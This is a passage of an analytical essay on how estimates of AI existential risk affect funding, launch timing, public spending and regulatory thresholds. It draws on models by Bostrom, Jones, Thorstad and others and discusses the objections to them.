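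Putera thought a rough date for AGI was enough, because a post about AI timelines had shown that the best governance work depends on whether AGI arrives before or after about 2030. He couldn't find an equivalent for p(doom). When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, Putera couldn't tell whether any of Carlsmith's recommendations had changed. But he praised a model by a writer called Froolow for leading to the practical advice that funders should prepare separate strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds instead of planning for a middling risk. *High-level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, by a risk analyst, makes choosing the thresholds the first step of any estimate.

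In September 2022 Nick Beckstead of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, published an estimate that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that loss of control of it would end humanity or drastically curtail its potential. The fund offered $500,000 for analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead wrote that better answers to the fund's questions about AI could change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

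Those thresholds are much coarser than a percentage point but much finer than harsimony's range of 1% to 99%. They only partly answer Putera, because the fund didn't specify which grants it would make at 7% or at 35%. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed and the fund's team resigned, so nobody learned what those grants would have been.

### Is a cut of 9 points worth the same everywhere?

Harsimony answered Shulman with an example. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% would both make the expected value of the future ten times greater, so the starting point doesn't matter much. The arithmetic is wrong:

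| | From 10% to 1% | From 99% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk | 9 points | 9 points |
| Risk divided by | 10 | 1.1 |
| Odds of catastrophe divided by | 11 | 11 |
| Chance of survival multiplied by | 1.1 | 10 |

Assume the future is worth V if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% then raises the expected value from 0.90V to 0.99V, a 10% increase. Cutting it from 99% to 90% raises the expected value from 0.01V to 0.10V, a tenfold increase. Harsimony seems to have mistaken a tenfold fall in the risk for a tenfold rise in the expected value.

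Both cuts add 0.09V, so someone who cared only about AI risk should pay the same for either, whatever the starting level. The starting level matters when the money could go to a different risk instead. If humanity has a 99% chance of dying from AI, most people saved by preventing a pandemic would probably be killed by AI anyway. A high AI risk therefore raises the priority of AI work by making work on other risks less valuable. It weakens the case for malaria nets much less, because a child who would have died this year benefits before any catastrophe arrives.

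### Surviving several risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget among several independent risks when the aim is to survive all of them. Let sᵢ be the chance of surviving risk i with no further spending. Let aᵢ be its addressability, the amount by which each unit of money raises that chance. If risk i receives vᵢ, then

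P(surviving everything) = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

The first unit of money spent on risk i multiplies this product by 1 + aᵢ/sᵢ. It should therefore go to the risk with the largest a/s, which is the one with the smallest s/a, a ratio called "complacency" in the paper. As money flows to that risk, its survival chance improves and its complacency rises. Once its complacency equals that of the next risk, the two share the money. In the best allocation, each funded risk gets an equal share of the budget, plus the average starting complacency of the funded risks, minus its own.

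In one paper's example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases that chance to 9% × 40% = 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it only to 4% × 80% = 3.2%. The 5-point increase for the deadlier catastrophe helps more than the 40-point increase for the other because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25 instead of 2.

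Suppose for now that a given amount of money reduces AI risk by the same number of percentage points at any level of risk. AI's priority is then proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the risk from AI. If p goes from 5% to 20%, the priority rises by about a fifth (0.95/0.80 = 1.19). If p goes from 10% to 90%, it rises 9-fold (0.90/0.10). Over harsimony's full range, from 1% to 99%, it rises 99-fold.

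A donor choosing between AI and pandemics might think humanity has a 95% chance of surviving pandemics. If AI risk is also 5%, the next dollar should go to AI when it would raise the chance of surviving AI by at least as many percentage points as it would raise the chance of surviving pandemics. If AI risk is 20%, the dollar has to buy only 84% as many points for AI, and if it is 90%, only about 11% as many. Guesses about how many points a dollar buys are surely wrong by much more than a fifth, so this donor gains little from settling whether AI risk is 5% or 20%, but could gain a lot from settling whether it is 10% or 90%.

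But the level matters more if money removes a share of the risk, or shifts its log-odds, instead of removing a fixed number of points. Addressability then depends on p as well:

| AI risk rises | Rise in priority if money removes fixed points | If it removes a fixed share | If it shifts log-odds by a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 20% | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold | 4-fold |
| From 10% to 90% | 9-fold | 81-fold | 9-fold |

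Harsimony's argument therefore works best for people who put the risk below about 20% and expect money to reduce it by a fixed number of percentage points. If a project would instead remove a tenth of whatever risk there is, even the difference between 5% and 20% could shift a lot of money. All these figures also depend on the risks being independent, which is doubtful for AI and pandemics because AI could help someone engineer a virus.

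### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people allocate money this way. American participants, recruited online, played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, and divided $100 million among three risks. For each risk, they read the probability of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on that risk would lower it. The researchers generated 120 such problems and gave each participant six. 783 people passed the checks in the first experiment, and 1,289 did in the second.

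Participants split the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is zero when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The participants' allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83.

Participants also paid too little attention to humanity's baseline chance of surviving each risk. The researchers fitted a simple rule that gives one weight to baseline survival and another to addressability. The weights that matched the best allocations were 3.63 for survival and 2.98 for addressability, while those that matched the participants' allocations were 0.97 and 2.39. Participants therefore gave addressability about four-fifths of its optimal weight, but baseline survival only about a quarter.

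The wording might have been the problem, because a fall in risk from 96% to 91% sounds small even though it more than doubles the chance of survival. So the second experiment described the same problems in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster. One group also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply that chance. Neither version helped, and the fitted weight on baseline survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of the group who saw it failed a comprehension check, compared with about a third of the others.

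The authors recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets side by side, each labelled with the overall risk it would leave. That is sensible, but they didn't test it, and they want the experiments repeated with policymakers. They also concede that real spending usually has diminishing returns, which would make an even split less of a mistake. The problems in the experiments used extreme numbers, with baseline survival anywhere from 1% to 99%. When every risk is below 10%, survival chances differ by a factor of at most 1.11, and a funder could ignore the difference with little loss. The mistake becomes serious for someone who puts the risk from AI at 80% or 90%.

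### What if the danger never ends?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that high risk often makes preventing a catastrophe less valuable, because a later catastrophe will probably kill the survivors' descendants. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model of Ord's in which every century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

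v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it, so the gain is f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if r is 0.2%, but 1/200 of a century if r is 20%.

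Danger from other sources has a similar effect. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) revisits Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of reducing biological risk. They imagined spending $250 billion to remove 1% of that risk, which in one of their models cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds the other risks humanity faces, the cost stays at $18 to $50 if the total risk is 1% per century, but rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if it is 20%. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. If the danger from AI returns every century, a donor choosing between preventing pandemics and fighting malaria therefore has a reason to care about it, even if they never give to AI safety.

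Many people who think the risk is high now expect it to drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries, a view called the "time of perils" hypothesis. Thorstad also models this, and finds that if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the perilous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares this to two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces this only for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, while the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

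If a perilous period lasts N centuries, with a risk r of catastrophe in each, and long safety follows, nearly all the value of removing a fixed share of this century's risk comes from the better chance of reaching safety. That value is proportional to r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, which rises with r until r = 1/N and then falls. A higher risk therefore always makes the cut more valuable if the danger lasts one century, but only up to 10% per century if it lasts ten. A donor can't tell from this century's p(doom) alone which case applies.

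The danger from AI may well be short. A reader of the second part of Thorstad's blog series suggested that AI will at some point either cause extinction or make it far less likely. *High risk, low reward* leaves that possibility aside as too large a subject for one paper, so its reasons for doubting the time of perils don't address this version of the idea, which matters most here.

Other critics argue that the hypothesis doesn't need to be likely. In a comment on the first part of the series, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Joe Benton imagined ten dangerous centuries followed by a much safer future. Benton divided the resulting value by 20 to allow for doubts about the model and still found it large enough to support work on existential risk. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, similarly argues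 that even a small chance of reaching near-zero risk leaves the expected value enormous. Thorstad replied to another commenter that assigning a probability to a model is no substitute for arguing for it.

Thorstad is right about that, but the same demand applies to a model in which the risk stays at 20% per century forever. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* compared 20 combinations of future risk and growth, and found that reducing risk has vast value only in some of them. Each of those results depends on a set of assumptions, including that the benefits of today's work last a long time.

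### Can one person make a difference?

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous payoff reminds many people of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is big enough, handing over the wallet still has positive expected value. Some people dismiss AI safety as a Pascal's mugging, and others reply that it can't be one because p(doom) is high.

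Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks both groups are wrong. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for a wallet. The chance that the stranger can do this is one in a "bajillion", though the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. The stranger says this can't be a mugging because the probability of hell is 50%. That should persuade nobody, because what matters is the chance that handing over the wallet changes the result, and the 50% doesn't affect that chance.

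A commenter replied that people usually mention a high p(doom) when discussing what society or the American government should do. Both sides then agreed that the argument works in that context, because a government could plausibly prevent a catastrophe. An individual needs a separate reason to think their own work would matter. Thornley believes most readers have one, since they are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

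Another commenter imagined a huge number of such payments that would together be certain to work. Someone who refused each payment because its own chance of working was tiny would let everyone go to hell. Similarly, ten thousand people who each reduce AI risk slightly might together reduce it a lot, and all of them could prefer that to none of them acting.

Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that a one-in-a-million chance isn't too small to act on, because people routinely insure against risks of that size or take steps to prevent them. Nora's own efforts would lower the risk by 0.8 in a million, which is close to that size, but she would still have to subtract the chance that her efforts backfire. People who fund a careful AI company and people who campaign for a pause may each suspect the other side of making a catastrophe more likely, and they could still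 disagree about this if they all put p(doom) at 90%.

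## How high must the risk be before building advanced AI is a bad bet?

A donor can often manage with a rough idea of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone deciding whether to build superintelligence at all may need a better one, because they have to weigh the risk against everything the technology might bring. Suppose extinction is worth nothing, a successful launch is worth S and never launching is worth N. If a launch carries a risk x, it is a good bet when (1 − x) × S is greater than N, or equivalently when

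x < 1 − N/S

This threshold is like the council's threshold for gritting roads. The risk x is the risk if we launch now, so it may be far from a person's p(doom). Nora's p(doom), for example, is 20%, but she thinks a launch without coordination is 80% likely to end badly, so 20% would be the wrong number to use for that launch.

### Forty years or 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures S and N in years of life for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now living will be dead within a century if nothing changes. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

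Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below 97%.

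More generally, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. A person with a constant death rate m can expect 1/m more years, so launching is the better bet when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The 97% depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing. If it added only 20 years, taking life expectancy from 40 to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60 = 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, the threshold would be 67%.

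Impatience lowers the threshold too. Someone who values each year of life 3% less than the year before would count the 40 years as about 18 and the 1,400 as only about 33, which lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%. Unequal access, even without impatience, would also lower it. If only one person in ten got the treatment and nobody knew in advance who, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 77%.

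Thresholds also differ from person to person. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, and someone with 60 years left should accept up to 25%.

### How long is it worth waiting?

The choice isn't really between now and never, because people could delay a launch while they make it safer. Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety work removes a constant share of the risk each year. If the risk today is p₀, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where r is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. Someone who waits t years gets whatever life they have in the meantime and then, if they are still alive, takes the gamble. Their life expectancy is

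E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Otherwise, rearranging the formula shows that it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk is 50% and falling by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting another year lowers it by about 5 percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but they lose a long life only if the launch would have gone well, so the loss is about half of 2.5%, or 1.25 points. The gain is about four times the loss, so waiting is worth it. If the risk were falling by only a hundredth of its value each year, waiting would gain half a point for the same loss, and launching at once would be better.

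With Bostrom's death rates and a starting risk of 50%, the model gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | 50% |
| 1% | 69% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait and safety barely improves. When it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that waiting longer gains little. An early launch is fairly safe after fast progress, but after slow progress it still carries a high risk of killing everyone. The longest delays come from a very high starting risk combined with slow progress. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years.

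The table also shows that 97% is the right threshold only if waiting would not reduce the risk. If a year's work would halve the risk, the threshold for someone with the same values drops to 3.4%. Someone told that the risk is 20% therefore can't tell whether to launch without also knowing how fast it is falling.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and get its help. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, then by 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends, whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before deploying it widely.

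He also considers developers who don't know the risk but can test for it. They should let the launch date depend on the results, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Developers are better off with the tests in both cases because they learn when caution is worthwhile.

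### If only humanity's survival counts

Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the aim is to get humanity safely through the arrival of superintelligence. Deaths matter in this model only if everyone dies. The danger of waiting is that something else, such as a war or an engineered plague, might wipe humanity out first. If the yearly chance of that is λ, Binder's rule is to wait as long as the probability of a successful launch grows each year by a proportion greater than λ.

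When the risk from AI falls at a constant rate r, this rule gives a threshold of λ/(λ + r). This is Bostrom's formula with humanity's yearly risk of extinction in place of a person's yearly risk of death, and it assumes no danger remains after a successful launch. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the AI risk is about 1%. Bostrom's threshold at the same rate of progress is 19%. So at any risk between 1% and 19%, someone trying to save the people now alive should launch, while someone trying to save the species should wait, even if they agree on every probability.

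Binder's threshold also depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. A 1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes would raise the threshold from about 1% to about 9%. If those other risks never decline, waiting forever is always a mistake, because one of them will eventually cause extinction.

### Wealth and long life

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, worked out how much risk of extinction this would justify. In the simplest version, society runs a powerful AI for T years. Consumption grows by g each year, but each year also carries a chance δ of extinction. The aim is to choose T to maximise

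e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today and u is the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from consumption. The first part is the chance of surviving and the second is how well off the survivors are.

The best plan is to keep the AI running until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the yearly risk of catastrophe. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, a ratio of roughly 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

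How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility (γ), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and the ratio reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, with a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.4) = 33%. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, so society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%. If γ is 3, the total risk at the stopping point is 2%.

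Doubling the yearly risk to 2% lowers g/δ to 5, which is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values γ takes. With 10% growth, the highest yearly risk anyone should accept is about 1.7%. Jones stresses that the 1% and 2% are made up, but nobody can currently tell which is closer to the truth, and the difference between them determines whether society should run the AI for up to 40 years or not at all.

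When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth isn't worth a large risk, because utility has a ceiling. With Jones's figures and γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If the alternative is to stay at today's level, infinite wealth is worth a risk of at most 1 − 6/7 = 14%. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, points out that if γ is 1, utility has no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

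Jones found that a large risk can be worth taking even when γ is high, if AI also helps people live longer. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they can be weighed directly against the years lost to extinction. By the first formula in this section, doubling everyone's remaining life would justify a risk of up to 50%, even if nobody became richer. Most of the gap between Jones's 4% and Bostrom's 97% therefore comes from what they expect AI to provide rather than from how much they dislike risk.

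Jones's simple model probably makes AI look too attractive in one respect, because it assumes that the economy wouldn't grow without AI. When Houlden allowed for ordinary growth of 2% a year, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15 in the case that changed most.

The thresholds and their main assumptions are:

| Model | What counts | Main assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
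|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, now or never | Years of life for people alive today | Life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400 | 97% |
| Bostrom, now or never | The same | It rises from 40 years to 60 | 33% |
| Bostrom, now or never | The same, each year valued 3% less than the last | It rises from 40 years to 1,400 | 44% |
| Bostrom, timing | Years of life for people alive today | 1,400 years; AI risk falls 10% a year | 19% |
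| Binder, timing | Humanity's survival | Other extinction risks of 0.1% a year; AI risk falls 10% a year | About 1% |
| Jones, γ = 1 | Consumption | 10% growth; 1% risk a year | 33% in total |
| Jones, γ = 2 | Consumption | The same | 4% in total |
| Jones, γ = 1, 2 or 3 | Consumption | 10% growth; 2% risk a year | None |

### Do future generations count?

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where many readers disliked it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand.

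Bostrom replied that he wouldn't claim that a view counting only existing people is the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated truth, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He had also considered people's concern for their relatives, which he thinks roughly cancels out, because wanting your children to live is a reason to delay AI and wanting your parents to live is a reason to hurry. He said that people's wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never do.

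Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher. He compared the view to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing other people to avoid it. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. He also thought that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive had a happy life.

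Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations and often leave those generations with large debts. Habryka agreed that people care more about the present, but pointed out that this is very different from not caring at all about extinction.

Habryka's distinction matters a great deal to the threshold. Suppose each person alive values the survival of humanity after their own generation as much as W extra years of life, and suppose humanity would survive without superintelligence. Launching is then a good bet when (1 − x) × (1,400 + W) > 40 + W, so the threshold is

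x < 1,360/(1,400 + W)

If W is zero, the threshold is Bostrom's 97%. It falls to 49% if people care about humanity's future as much as about their own 1,400 years, to 12% if W is 10,000 years, and to about 1.3% if W is 100,000 years. The threshold would be higher if superintelligence also made humanity's future longer or better, as Bostrom thinks it might.

One commenter tested the timing model similarly by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for a purely selfish person is 8 months. Someone willing to make the sacrifice could wait 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and still expect to live about 1,000 more years. A tenth is an arbitrary amount but not an extreme one, and it delays every launch in Bostrom's basic timing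 table by at least 4 years, so immediate launch is no longer the best choice in any of those cases.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that even the selfish version describes what people want. He expects that ordinary people, if asked, would reject a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

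In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said that an analysis of the risks can help whoever decides about AI, just as it can help a patient who makes the final decision about surgery. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström, because all eight billion people would undergo the same operation, and a small group of executives and officials might decide when it begins.

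Another commenter noticed that the now-or-never model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom says in a footnote that p(doom) could be read as the expected share of people who die, which is 97% in both cases. Most people would find the second case monstrous, though the first may be worse because it would probably leave no descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari raises a related doubt about Jones's models, asking whether human extinction is the same as the death of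 every individual.

### What else could happen?

All of these models treat extinction as the worst outcome. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the people who control AI might instead keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. If a failed launch did as much harm as 1,400 years of good life would do good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from Bostrom's 97% to 49%, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

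Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 200, people would lose much less by waiting. With the AI risk falling by 10% a year, the timing threshold would drop from 19% to about 4%. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait, and he works through cases in which death rates fall before the launch. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such advances are, although they could greatly change the answer. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late instead of early.

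Another objection, that people following the model would wait forever, is mistaken because the best delay shrinks as safety work lowers the risk. Suppose the best delay is three years. One might expect it to be three years again a year later, because the people then alive will again have 40 years left on average. But the year of safety work will have brought the risk closer to the threshold, which stays the same, so the formula will then give a delay of two years.

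Bostrom thinks people could put off a launch forever for other reasons. They might always intend to launch soon, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, so that each new group has reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a world where a single body controls the timing.

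He also warns that a real pause could go badly. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military, computing power might build up during the pause and make progress more abrupt afterwards, or a temporary ban might become permanent. For these reasons, he says his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

### When the probability settles it

How much p(doom) matters to this decision depends on where a person's values put the threshold. Someone who cares only about living people, expects 1,400 years of life and thinks waiting achieves nothing should launch whether p(doom) is 10%, 50% or 90%. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, and thinks a few more years of work would make AI much safer, should wait at any of those levels. A better estimate of p(doom) would help neither of them much, but evidence about how fast the risk is falling could help both a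 lot.

A better estimate is most useful to people with thresholds in between, such as the 33% that comes from a gain of 20 years. They should launch if the risk is 20% and refuse if it is 50%, and serious people hold each of these views. If they could only narrow the risk to between 10% and 60%, they couldn't choose without also deciding how to act under uncertainty. Lashkari suggests that they could plan for the highest probability that seems plausible. They would then refuse, and would change their minds only if evidence ruled out risks above 33%.

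## How does the level of risk affect public spending, safety limits and personal plans?

A government that can't control when superintelligence arrives still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit it, mostly by working and shopping less. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade, so giving up a similar share of GDP might be worthwhile. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to spend on Covid.

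The calculation behind it uses the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, not the worth of a particular person. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they spend $10 million and can expect to save one life. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost over that time, and spending 5% to 10% of income a year might be reasonable. The calculation doesn't include any value for future generations.

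### How much should a government spend?

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and real spending might remove only part of it. Jones's model therefore needs several quantities besides the risk:

- p, the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything on reducing it (1% in the baseline case)
- φ, the share of that risk that money could ever remove (a half)
- ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending one year's entire GDP would remove (a half)
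- T, the number of years until the danger arrives (10)
- v, the value of the life people would have left by then, measured in years of average consumption (about 120)

The first dollar is worth spending when, approximately,

ξ × T × φ × p × v > 1

With the baseline figures, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. The best amount is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

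The risk p and the removable share φ appear only as a product. A 20% risk of which money could remove a fortieth calls for the same spending as a 1% risk of which it could remove half. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, works differently, as Jones's full formula shows when applied to a wider range of risks:

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best yearly spending if a year's GDP removes half the removable risk | Best yearly spending if it removes a tenth |
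|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None |
| 0.5% | 8% of GDP | None |
| 1% | 16% | None |
| 2% | 23% | 8% |
| 5% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 40% | 49% |
| 20% | 46% | 61% |

At low risks, weak methods of reducing the risk aren't worth paying for. At high risks, they justify more spending than strong methods, because strong methods soon remove most of the risk that money can remove. The bottom rows are hard to take literally, since no government could usefully spend half of GDP on AI safety. But they suggest that a government now spending almost nothing has little use for a better estimate if it already believes the risk is above 2%. Between 0.1% and 2%, a better estimate could determine whether it should spend anything.

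Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with each quantity drawn at random from a range. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, and both φ and ξ from zero to about one. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, spending at least 1% was best in 87% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 13%. Valuing one future generation as large as the present one had almost the same effect.

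The 65% is a share of the assumptions tested, not the chance that the spending would pay off. Jones chose the ranges for those assumptions, and the range for ξ is not based on data. Someone who doubts that money can buy much safety could reasonably draw ξ from a range between zero and a tenth, and many more runs would then justify no spending.

Lashkari thinks the comparison with Covid is weaker than it looks, because Covid deaths were visible and the cost of preventing them was well defined. He also suggests a comparison with climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. By that standard, spending 1% of GDP on AI risk, or about $850 per American a year, would be large but not unheard of. Lashkari adds that most proposals for making AI safer would affect how fast it develops. Any resulting delay in AI's benefits would be a loss that Jones's model leaves out.

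Someone's p(doom) may be too low to use as p in this model, because it may already allow for safety spending.

### How other industries limit risk

Regulators of dangerous technologies often set a limit on how likely a disaster may be, rather than a budget. A company whose estimate is above the limit has to add safeguards before it can go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, regulators commonly tell operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate"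 to the benefit.

Most regulators seem to have copied their safety limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and only a few systematically weighed costs against benefits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the regulator.

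Suppose an AI regulator adopted the most lenient of those figures and lowered it in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that killed all 8.3 billion people would have to be less likely than about 1 in 8 trillion a year. A 1% risk from AI over the next ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly eight billion times the limit. The regulator wouldn't need to know whether p(doom) is 1% or 90%, because AI would exceed the limit in both cases.

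Copying a limit like this ignores what people get in return for the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but might accept a 1% risk from the life-saving surgery in Bostrom's comparison. Koessler and colleagues accept that larger benefits can justify a looser limit, and they think AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. A regulator who tried to take those benefits into account would face the disagreements that produced thresholds from about 1% to 97% for launching superintelligence.

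### The Compton constant

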